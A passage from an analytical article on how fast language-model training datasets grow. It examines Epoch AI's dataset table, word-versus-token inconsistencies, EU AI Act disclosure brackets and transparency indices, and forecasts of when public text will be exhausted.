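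The choice of models also matters when a forecaster compares data with compute. The 5x growth in training compute is for the top five language models, while the 3.7x growth in dataset size is for all listed language models. Since C ≈ 6ND, combining the two would imply that parameter counts grow by only 5/3.7, or 1.35x a year, but that estimate mixes two groups of models and isn't valid for either.

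Equal weighting also means that the dataset for Llama 4, a family of models from Meta, counts three times, because the family has three entries in the table, each with 30 trillion datapoints. The *Epoch Database Guide* describes a field for excluding the smaller members of a family from statistics to prevent such double counting, but all three entries are in the published table.

### Growth measured from one large model to another

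A simpler method is to calculate the growth between a large dataset from an early year and one from a recent year. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-3, from May 2020, at 3.7 × 10¹¹ datapoints and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, from April 2025, at 3.6 × 10¹³. The second dataset is 97 times the size of the first and the dates are 4.92 years apart, so the yearly growth factor is 97^(1/4.92), or about 2.5x.

This agrees nicely with the Safety Report, but the agreement depends on the two models chosen.

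| Start | End | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Qwen3, April 2025 | 97x | 2.5x |
| M6-T, March 2021 | Qwen3, April 2025 | 19x | 2.0x |
| GNMT, September 2016 | Qwen3, April 2025 | 92x | 1.7x |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 405x | 3.2x |

GPT-3 never held the record in this table, though its fame makes it a convenient starting point. GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, has 390 billion datapoints, compared with GPT-3's 370 billion. Starting from GNMT lowers the growth rate to 1.7x. There is a good reason to leave GNMT out, because it learned from pairs of sentences, while GPT-3 learned from web pages and books. But without GNMT, the series no longer shows the record for language data in general.

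The table lists Alibaba's M6-T with 1.9 trillion datapoints, five times as many as GPT-3, which came out less than a year earlier. No model in the table exceeded M6-T until GPT-4 in March 2023. But M6-T was trained on images as well as text, so its total can't be compared directly with a count of words. It also used only about a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute. The estimated growth rate for data is 2.0x a year if M6-T is included and 2.5x if it is excluded.

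The gpt-oss-120b entry, for an openly released OpenAI model, pulls the rate in the other direction, and there are strong reasons to distrust it.

A line fitted to many models is much less sensitive to a single entry than a comparison of two models. Removing both gpt-oss models from the table lowers the line's 3.7x by less than 0.1, while one doubtful entry can change the comparison from 2.5x to 3.2x. However, the comparison is about large datasets, whereas the line is about the average model, which is not the quantity most forecasters want.

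### Words and tokens in the same column

The *Epoch Database Guide* specifies words as the unit for dataset size, but many sizes in the table are in tokens. GPT-3's listed size of 3.7 × 10¹¹ matches a count in words, since its five sources held 499 billion tokens, or about 374 billion words at 0.75 words per token. The entry for Llama 3.1 405B, 1.6 × 10¹³, is its 15.6 trillion tokens, rounded.

The table also lists training compute, which can be used to check the dataset sizes of other models. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, compute divided by six times the parameter count (C/6N) gives the approximate number of tokens seen in training. If the model made one pass through its data, the listed size divided by C/6N should be about 1 for an entry in tokens and about 0.75 for an entry in words.

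| Model | Published | Tokens implied by compute | Size in the table | Ratio | Likely unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | April 2022 | 0.77 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 0.75 | words |
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 2.0 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.75 | words |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 1.9 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 1.04 | tokens |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 0.74 | words |
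| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 8.8 trillion | 6.8 trillion | 0.77 | words |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.02 | tokens |

Any one of these ratios could have another cause, such as a model being trained on a quarter of its text twice, but four models from four developers are unlikely to all come out so close to 0.75 by coincidence. The two Llama 2 models, which Meta released together, are the clearest case. Their compute implies about 2 trillion tokens for each, yet their listed sizes differ by a third.

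The unit also did not change on a single date. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it revised its instructions for estimating dataset sizes in June 2024, but the entry for Llama 2-70B, released a year earlier, is in tokens. The table lists DBRX, which Databricks released in March 2024, at 9 trillion, while Villalobos and colleagues give it 12 trillion tokens. Both list Llama 3-70B, released three weeks later, at 15 trillion. The largest dataset therefore grew by 67% in those three weeks according to the table, but by 25% when both datasets are measured in tokens.

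Our World in Data repeats the confusion. Its page first says that the unit for language would be individual tokens, and a few lines later that it is words.

Switching from words to tokens partway through the series does not change the fifteen-year trend much. It adds a single jump of a third, which would account for only about 0.1 of the 3.7x growth rate even if it came at the worst possible date. The unit also makes little difference to the growth rate between GPT-3 and Qwen3, which falls from 2.5x to 2.4x if GPT-3's dataset is counted as 499 billion tokens.

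That comparison has a second inconsistency. The 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 are the total in its sources, but training used only 300 billion. Qwen3's compute implies that its 36 trillion are tokens seen in training. Comparing tokens seen in training for both models gives growth of 120x, or 2.6x a year. The field's definition may also be changing. The 2024 guide defines it as distinct datapoints, but it is labeled "Training dataset size (total)" in a copy of the database's chart tool that Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, saved in 2026. "Total" could mean the whole dataset or all the tokens seen.

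Villalobos and colleagues avoided mixing units by defining dataset size in tokens from the start, but they found that common tokenizers produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte of text.

### Sizes worked out from compute

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on the same day in August 2025, but Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion datapoints for the first and 23 trillion for the second. This sixfold difference is odd because models in the same family usually share most of their training data, as the three Llama 4 models do. The 150 trillion figure is also about four times the size of Qwen3's dataset, and more than the 130 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for all the text in Common Crawl.

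The listed dataset sizes may have been calculated by dividing compute by six times the number of active parameters, since both models are mixture-of-experts models. Dividing the listed compute by six times the listed dataset size gives 5.4 billion active parameters for the larger model and 4.0 billion for the smaller, compared with OpenAI's figures of 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion. Rounding and a deduction for post-training could explain the differences.

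A match alone is weak evidence that Epoch calculated dataset size from compute, since the equation also holds for Llama 3.1, whose token count Meta published. For gpt-oss, however, the implausible size and the difference between the two models make this likely. If so, the entries contain no separate information about data, and any error in the compute figure carries over into the dataset size, as does any compute spent on post-training. If the models trained on the same text several times, the result would also count the repeated tokens, although the guide specifies distinct datapoints.

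A forecaster who uses such estimates to study how data grows alongside compute is reasoning circularly. Compute values inferred from benchmark scores have a similar problem, and Epoch AI lets users filter them out by estimation method.

When the parameter count is unknown too, an analyst needs another assumption. Villalobos and colleagues used the finding of Hoffmann and colleagues that the best use of a compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, so

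D = √(20C/6)

For OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, whose developers hadn't reported dataset sizes, they derived a figure of about 13 trillion tokens from a compute estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They used this figure only to check that both models' datasets were probably within an order of magnitude of the largest known ones, and left both models out of the fit. Epoch AI's table does include GPT-4, with 4.9 trillion datapoints and less than half as much compute as that estimate.

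The formula gives 11 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, somewhat below the true 15.6 trillion, and 4 trillion for Qwen3, a ninth of the true number. Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. The formula would therefore underestimate the datasets of the models with the most data for their size.

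Compute growth provides a rough check on the growth rate of data. If dataset size is proportional to the square root of training compute, compute growing 5x a year implies data growing √5, or 2.2x, a year. A gradual move towards more tokens per parameter would raise that rate. Growth of 2.4x or 2.5x a year is therefore about what we would expect for the largest runs, while a sustained 3.7x would require tokens per parameter to rise steeply every year.

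### Missing models and a missing entry

Epoch AI's table contains no version of Claude or Gemini, and no GPT-5, because their developers don't publish dataset sizes. From 2024 onwards, most models in the table come from developers who released them openly or described them in a technical report. Meta and Chinese companies such as Alibaba account for most of the largest datasets. If closed developers use more data than open ones, the true record for dataset size is higher than the table shows. The estimated growth rate would be too low only if that gap were also widening, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether it is.

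The table also stops in August 2025, before most of the models that now lead capability rankings were released. A growth rate calculated from it describes openly documented models up to that month, so a forecaster in 2026 has to extrapolate to the present.

The 5 November 2026 version of Epoch AI's trends dashboard gives a growth rate of 5x a year for training compute but none for dataset size or algorithmic efficiency. The June 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* still had entries for the size of language datasets, the largest dataset used to train a language model, and compute efficiency in language models. At its launch, Epoch AI announced that it would cover both the use of data for training and algorithmic improvements.

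The two may not have disappeared at the same time. A December 2025 copy of the page, saved in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI*, still has an entry for algorithmic progress, with a confidence label of "likely", compared with "confident" for training compute. By then the page's menu had sections for model performance, AI companies, hardware, training runs and data centres, but none for data.

On the current dashboard, Epoch AI gives no reason for dropping either rate. The problems with the data series would be reason enough, but it may equally have wanted a shorter page. The opening text still names software efficiency as a driver of AI progress and says that training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance, but it gives a growth figure only for compute.

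## What developers disclose about their training data

Epoch AI can list a dataset's size only if the developer has published the size or enough information to work it out. OpenAI published the size and mix of GPT-3's training data in 2020. Three years later, its technical report on GPT-4 left out the dataset, the parameter count and the training compute. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models.

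Like OpenAI with GPT-4, developers of later closed models have disclosed little about their training data. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a document released with the model, OpenAI explains how it filters personal information and harmful material out of its data. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, describes the passages on training data in the model cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as very brief. Maynard found in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Anthropic's model cards up to Fable 5 also covered the data briefly, in a paragraph of prose.

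Meta disclosed more about Llama 3. It published the total number of tokens and a rough breakdown: half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. It didn't name the websites or books the text came from.

### Open weights, token counts and released text

Companies usually call a model open when anyone can download its weights, the learned values of its parameters. An outsider can use the weights to count the parameters (N) exactly, but not to work out how many tokens (D) the model was trained on.

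| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | closed | 300 billion seen, from sources of 499 billion | unreleased |
| GPT-4, 2023 | closed | unpublished | unreleased |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | open | 15.6 trillion | unreleased |
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | open | no exact figure | unreleased |
| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | open | 5.5 trillion, then 100 billion | released |
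| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | closed | more than 10 trillion | unreleased |

The missing count for gpt-oss-120b is probably why Epoch AI's table lists an implausible dataset size for it. Newer open-weight models are not necessarily better documented. In its tracker *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin gives the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for transparency about its training data. It gives two closed models higher grades, a C+ for GPT-6 Astra and a C for Claude Opus 5.

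A published token count is more useful to a forecaster than open weights, but outsiders cannot verify it unless the developer also releases the text. With the text, they can count the tokens again using another tokenizer or look for duplicates. Su and colleagues could check FineWeb-Edu for near-duplicates because Penedo and colleagues had put the dataset online. Nobody outside Meta can run such checks on Llama 3's training data, which Meta has not released.

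### Competition, copyright and court records

Developers have a reason to hide both the size and the make-up of a dataset from competitors. Copyright mainly gives them a reason to hide the sources, since a list of books or websites would help copyright owners decide whether to sue. A total token count doesn't show whose work was used, so fear of lawsuits explains missing source lists better than missing totals.

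*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts the settlement in one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, at $1.5 billion, which shows that the legal risk is real. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The later settlement covered roughly half a million works, partly because many of the copies were duplicates and many books had no registered copyright.

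At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, seven million copies would be 700 billion tokens and half a million works would be 50 billion. The ruling was about the copies Anthropic had collected, and the company trained its models on selections from them, so neither figure is the size of a training dataset. Even 700 billion tokens would be only 7% of a dataset of 10 trillion. Lawsuits over books can show that a developer had a particular source, but they aren't a good way to learn how much text it used in total.

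### Which models drop out of the series

Some of the most important developers stopped publishing dataset sizes at about the same time, which can distort the estimated trend in a way that random gaps would not. Google and DeepMind account for 8 of the 24 models from 2022 in Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes, including PaLM and Chinchilla. Their last entry is PaLM 2, from May 2023. OpenAI's last closed model in the table is GPT-4, from March 2023.

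The open developers that now top the table may make different choices from closed ones. A company that expects people to run its model on their own hardware has a reason to keep the model small and train it on a lot of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token. A closed developer with the same compute could have chosen a larger model and fewer tokens. But closed developers may have more compute, and they can train on conversations with their customers. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, so the leading closed models' datasets could be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

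Meta may also have stopped disclosing specific dataset sizes. Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 4 models at 30 trillion datapoints. For Muse Spark, from 2026, Maynard found only the range "more than 10 trillion tokens" in the summary that Meta published under European law. That range is too broad to show whether Meta's dataset grew or shrank.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index scores companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its licensed data or the energy used in training. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition, they gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to help find documents and people to check each result.

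The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that release open weights did not reliably score higher either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for all companies.

The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. The new companies don't explain all of it, because scores also fell for companies scored in both years, by 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google, 5 for Anthropic and 2 for Amazon. Harder indicators could still account for some of those drops. There were also clear reversals. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it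 had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but in 2025 it disclosed no compute figure.

Twenty of the 2025 indicators concern data. Twelve cover how a company acquired its data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover the data's properties. Only one of the twenty is about size. A company could therefore score well by disclosing a lot about its crawlers, licences and data workers, without giving forecasters a dataset size to track.

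### The European Union's size brackets

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including open models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. This covers all the large language models discussed here. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

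Providers have to use a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For each kind of data, they tick one of three boxes.

| Kind of data | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, in tokens | under 1 billion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
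| Audio or video, in hours | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

These boxes are better defined than most published dataset sizes. Providers have to count the data after pre-processing and before training, and include every stage from pre-training to post-training. This removes much of the ambiguity about which stage of filtering a figure describes. However, providers may leave out datasets that keep changing, they don't have to name their tokenizer, and the form has no instruction on whether to count repeated text again.

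The form's boxes cover wide ranges. The middle one for text spans a factor of 10,000, which is ten years of growth at 2.5x a year. It would include both BERT, a 2018 Google model trained on 3.3 billion words, and Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 NVIDIA model trained on nearly 9 trillion tokens. The top box starts at 10 trillion tokens, which was already too low when the Commission published the form in July 2025. Of the 14 models from 2025 in Epoch AI's table, 11 have more than 10 trillion datapoints.

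Few companies complied quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. The same group had found 39 by early August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's tracker has since reached 80 and lists another 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which none has been found, including gpt-oss and several versions of Gemini. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since there is no central register to check. The lab's researchers found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident.

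The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. It asked more than 30 companies about missing summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requests should produce more summaries, but a company can meet the requirement to report dataset size by ticking a box.

### What the published summaries contain

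OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical of disclosures from leading developers. OpenAI selected the largest size range for text, images, audio and video. It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and reported that its own crawler had collected data between about March 2013 and May 2026. It also used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, material from professionals and other people, and interactions with products such as ChatGPT. The summary gives no amounts for any of these sources, so readers can't calculate how much of the text came from the web.

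The form's boxes for different kinds of data may also overlap. OpenAI says the audio and video are represented partly by transcripts, so an hour of speech could count both as an hour of audio and as several thousand tokens of text. The form doesn't rule out this double counting.

Under the template, a large provider should list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content. OpenAI instead described types of sites, such as research repositories and government resources. The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had listed its domains, and that most providers that used Common Crawl had not said which versions. If they had, an outsider could look up how much text those versions contain and estimate an upper limit on that part of the dataset.

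Blankvoort and colleagues grade the summaries on 242 criteria, grouped into transparency and usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab gave GPT-5.5's summary about 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness, taking off points mainly because the answers were too general. Summaries from small, openly documented projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus, scored much higher. But these projects are far from the frontier, so their documentation does little to fill the gap in the growth series.

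### How much growth one bracket can hide

Calculating a growth rate requires at least two sizes and two dates. Each summary now includes the date the model went on the European market. OpenAI ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" for GPT-5.2, which it introduced there on 11 December 2025. It ticked the same box for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra, which followed on 3 September.

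The first and last of these models are 266 days apart. At 2.5x a year, the dataset would have nearly doubled in that time. But the summaries are equally consistent with any of the following hypothetical histories.

| GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 15 trillion | none | 1x |
| 15 trillion | 30 trillion | 2x | 2.6x |
| 15 trillion | 75 trillion | 5x | 9.1x |
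| 60 trillion | 15 trillion | down by three quarters | 0.15x |

Comparing companies doesn't reveal a growth rate either, because the only firm information about size is whether each dataset is above or below 10 trillion tokens. In a snapshot of 11 summaries, Maynard counted six in the top size range for text (above 10 trillion tokens), five in the middle range and none in the smallest. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are in the top range with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters.

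### The case for coarse ranges and the case for finer ones

The European Commission chose wide ranges to protect trade secrets. Under the Act, a summary should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, and its main purpose is to help people enforce their rights. A novelist who wants to find out whether a company used her book needs to know where the data came from, and a more exact token count would not help her. The form requires more detail about sources than about token counts.

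A token count can also help rivals estimate a model's size. Suppose a rival estimates from a developer's chips that a training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer then discloses that the model saw 50 trillion tokens, the rival can use C ≈ 6ND to estimate that it has about 1.7 trillion active parameters, and from that estimate what it costs to run. If the developer discloses only "more than 10 trillion", the rival learns only that the model has fewer than about 8 trillion active parameters.

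This argument is weaker than it looks because outside estimates of compute for closed models can easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, and the error carries over to the parameter count. Meta and Alibaba have published token totals for years and have continued to compete. A total also gives no information about the mix of sources or the filters, which are probably harder to copy. Open Future's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024), a proposal that predates the Commission's final template, put the total size of the training data first. Maynard argues that the top range is of little use to regulators if it includes both 12 trillion and 50 trillion tokens.

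Researchers could track dataset growth without exact numbers if developers reported ranges that double in size, such as 10 to 20 trillion tokens, 20 to 40 trillion, and so on. If a developer moved from the 10 to 20 trillion range to the 160 to 320 trillion range in three years, its dataset would have grown by a factor between 8 and 32, or between 2.0x and 3.2x per year. That interval is about as wide as the 1.9x to 3.0x that Villalobos and colleagues calculated from published sizes. Even with a perfect estimate of compute, the rival in the earlier example would still be unsure of the parameter count by a factor of two. The ranges would be much less informative over a single year, since a move to the next one could mean almost no growth or nearly a fourfold increase.

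California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the number of datapoints. Developers may give that number in general ranges, and the law doesn't specify how wide the ranges can be. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

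The European Commission can revise its form, but most of the political pressure comes from copyright holders. In its reply to a European Parliament resolution on copyright, the European Commission (2026) summarises the demands as full enforcement, easier licensing, more transparency and fair pay for rightsholders. A revision that meets them would probably improve the lists of sources before changing the size ranges.

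Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training data was below 10 trillion tokens, while Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it was above. If OpenAI publishes a summary for GPT-4 by the August 2027 deadline for older models, even the current boxes will show whether the total is above or below 10 trillion.

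## How much text is left to train on

To judge how long dataset growth can last, forecasters compare the largest datasets with the stock of text, the estimated amount of human-written text that developers could train on. In the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected a single training run to use all of it by about 2028.

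The estimate covers only public text. It excludes text too poor to train on and counts the rest more than once, because a model can benefit from training on good text several times.

### Counting the pages in Google's index

No complete list of web pages exists, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many pages Google has indexed, using a 2016 method from van den Bosch and colleagues. They measured what share of pages contain certain words in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the collection and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Any one word gives a noisy estimate, so they used 100 words, from common to rare. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

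Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, or around 2,000 for each of its roughly 250 billion pages, compared with 130 trillion in Common Crawl. Common Crawl has about 75 billion unique addresses.

The method works only if words are as common in Google's index as in the sample, which might not be true if the two contain different mixes of languages. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one observatory of online languages put the English share of the web at about 20% in 2023. Using the lower share would make the estimate of the index's size 2.25 times larger. Google's result counts are unreliable too. Its programming interface, which Villalobos and colleagues used, reports about twice as many results as its website does for the same search.

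They were also surprised to find that Google's index had not grown steadily over the past decade, even though the number of internet users rises by about 1.8% a year. Pages may be disappearing about as fast as new ones appear, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be limiting the size of its index to save money, or both Google and Common Crawl may be missing growth outside Western countries.

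### From 500 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

Filtering reduces the 500 trillion tokens, but training on the remaining text more than once raises the effective total. Villalobos and colleagues say that allowing for repetition raised their estimate by a factor of 2 to 5, so filtering must keep between 12% and 30% of the raw text to reach 300 trillion. For example, keeping a fifth would leave 100 trillion tokens, and three passes over them would bring the total to 300 trillion.

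Su and colleagues got 4.4 trillion tokens of original English text from Common Crawl for Nemotron-CC, which allows a rough check of the published estimate. If other languages yield as much usable text per page, all of Common Crawl would provide about 10 trillion tokens, and an index four times as large about 40 trillion. Multiplying by 2 to 5 to account for repeated passes gives 80 to 200 trillion. That is towards the bottom of the published interval, so the true stock may well be below 300 trillion, although a developer short of text could get more by filtering less strictly than Su and colleagues did.

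The 300 trillion figure already includes repeated passes, so the right comparison is with the number of tokens seen in training. Comparing it with unique tokens would overstate how long the stock will last.

### Two projections of how much text developers will use

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of the largest datasets in two ways. The first extends the historical growth rate they had fitted, 2.4x a year. The second derives dataset size from compute using the square-root rule described earlier, under which 5x the compute calls for about 2.2x the data.

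The second projection uses a 2022 forecast of the largest affordable training run, which allows spending to rise as high as 1% of world output. In this forecast, limits on money, chips and electricity slow the growth of compute, so the projected growth of data slows too. The two projections stay close until around 2030 and then diverge.

Villalobos and colleagues thought the historical projection was simpler but hard to reconcile with reasonable assumptions about compute. They averaged the projections' probabilities for each year, giving each projection equal weight. The median year in which a training run would use the full stock was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. They expected the stock to have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by then. Training on that much text at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

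### Why small models use up the text sooner

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text. Reaching a given quality this way takes more training compute, but the model takes less compute to run. Villalobos and colleagues use "5x overtraining" to mean 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For the same training compute, the overtrained model has 1/√5 as many parameters and is trained on √5 (about 2.2) times as many tokens.

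In a small economic model of how much overtraining would be profitable, a developer divides a fixed compute budget between training, which takes 6ND FLOP, and serving customers, which takes 2N FLOP per token. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. If customers are only moderately sensitive to price, the most profitable choice is close to 20 tokens per parameter. If they are more sensitive to price, 5x overtraining is best, and with somewhat stronger responses to both price and quality, the best level is about 100x. Nobody had measured these sensitivities, so the result is a range of possibilities.

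With 5x overtraining, the stock would last until 2027, when a training run of only about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use it up. Villalobos and colleagues found that the stock would run out in 2025 with 100x overtraining.

Small models already exceed these ratios. Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by nearly 100x. Alibaba trained its smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens as its largest, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. Such models use little compute, so they don't need an unusually large dataset. The stock of text would run out early only if a developer overtrained one of the largest models to the same degree, and no published dataset size suggests that anyone did so in 2025.

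### How the date depends on the growth rate

The date can also be calculated from a single large dataset. If a dataset has D tokens and the largest datasets grow by a factor of g each year, they will reach a stock of S tokens after t years, where

t = ln(S/D) / ln g

Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, from April 2025, are a convenient starting point. Datasets would have to grow 8.3x from there to reach 300 trillion. The table uses the highest and lowest growth rates described earlier, the 2.5x from the *International AI Safety Report*, and the 2.2x that follows from compute growth.

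| Growth per year | 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | February 2026 | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 2.5x | June 2026 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2.2x (√5) | August 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 1.7x | April 2027 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

For a stock of 300 trillion tokens, the choice of growth rate shifts the date when the text would run out by more than two years. Uncertainty about the size of the stock matters about as much. If datasets grow 2.2x a year, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last almost three years longer than one of 100 trillion, so even a large correction to the estimated stock changes the forecast only modestly.

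The table's dates assume a fixed stock of text. If the stock grows to 400 trillion tokens, the date for datasets growing 2.2x per year moves from December 2027 to April 2028, which agrees with the published median.

The 3.7x row is the least plausible because that rate describes the average language model in Epoch AI's table, not the largest ones. It is still useful as a warning, since someone who took that rate at face value would expect the text to run out this year.

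### The 2022 forecast

The first version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave a much earlier date. It predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by mid-2024 if datasets kept growing at the historical rate, or by early 2024 if they grew with compute. The 90% intervals together ran from early 2023 to late 2025. Fortune (2024) described this as a 2026 cutoff, which is the outer edge of the forecast rather than its centre.

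Villalobos and colleagues defined high-quality text by looking at three datasets that developers had used for language models. About half of each was text from the web, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, news and code. They estimated how much text existed in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30–50% of the largest dataset of this kind. They arrived at 9 trillion words, or roughly 11 trillion tokens, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion words.

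The largest datasets reached the estimated stock of text in the spring of 2024, with DBRX and Llama 3, almost exactly when forecast. They kept growing, and a year later Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens exceeded even the top of the interval, about 21 trillion tokens.

The error came from underestimating the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the revision to two findings from 2023. The first was that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than books and papers, which made their estimate of high-quality text 5x larger. The second was that models could be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of 2 to 5. Applying these corrections to their rounded starting figure of 10 trillion tokens gives 100 to 250 trillion, somewhat less than the new central estimate.

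The stock of usable text therefore depends partly on developers' methods. Better filters could enlarge it again. But the 2026 repetition studies described earlier suggest that repeated tokens lose value faster than the 2023 formula predicts, in at least some training setups, which would make the stock smaller.

### The largest datasets disclosed in 2026

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, but the dataset sizes developers have disclosed since then show whether it is on track so far. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, growth of 2.2x a year would have brought datasets to 80 trillion tokens by April 2026, and growth of 1.7x a year would have brought them to 61 trillion.

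The datasets that open developers have described this year are smaller. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of openly released models that runs to February 2026, gives 28.5 trillion tokens for Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and 30.5 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Kimi figure includes some visual tokens and the text that an earlier version had already trained on. DeepSeek (2026) reports pre-training its V4 models, released on 24 April, on more than 32 trillion tokens.

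None of these is clearly larger than Qwen3's dataset from a year earlier, and all are smaller than the 40 trillion tokens that Tramel lists for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also from April 2025. (Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for the same model.) If the largest dataset in April 2026 was about 32 trillion tokens, the calculation has to restart from that date with a slightly lower number. The date for reaching 300 trillion tokens then moves to January 2028 if datasets grow 3.7x a year, February 2029 at 2.2x and July 2030 at 1.7x.

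Individual developers' datasets have grown. DeepSeek's grew from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 to at least 32 trillion for V4 in 16 months, or about 1.8x a year. Zhipu AI's grew from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion in about seven months, or 1.4x a year. Alibaba had earlier doubled its dataset in the seven months between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Some of this growth may be catching up, since DeepSeek's and Zhipu AI's earlier datasets were smaller than the largest of the time.

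These figures suggest a later date than 2028, but only for open models. OpenAI has said only that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens, so the total could be 30 trillion or 200 trillion. Nobody outside the leading companies can rule out that one of them has already reached the low end of the estimated stock.

### Private text

Public web pages contain only part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms such as Facebook by multiplying the number of users, posts per user and average post length. At about one post and five comments each per month, Facebook's three billion users would produce around 100 trillion tokens over ten years. They then divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to estimate all such text. This gave 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook and 140 trillion using Reddit, a public platform included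 as a check. They took an average of 760 trillion and expected it to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Messages add a similar amount. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which Villalobos and colleagues converted to 165 trillion tokens a year. (They counted 4.5 tokens for an average message of 5.66 words. At their own rate of 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, which would raise the total to roughly 260 trillion.)

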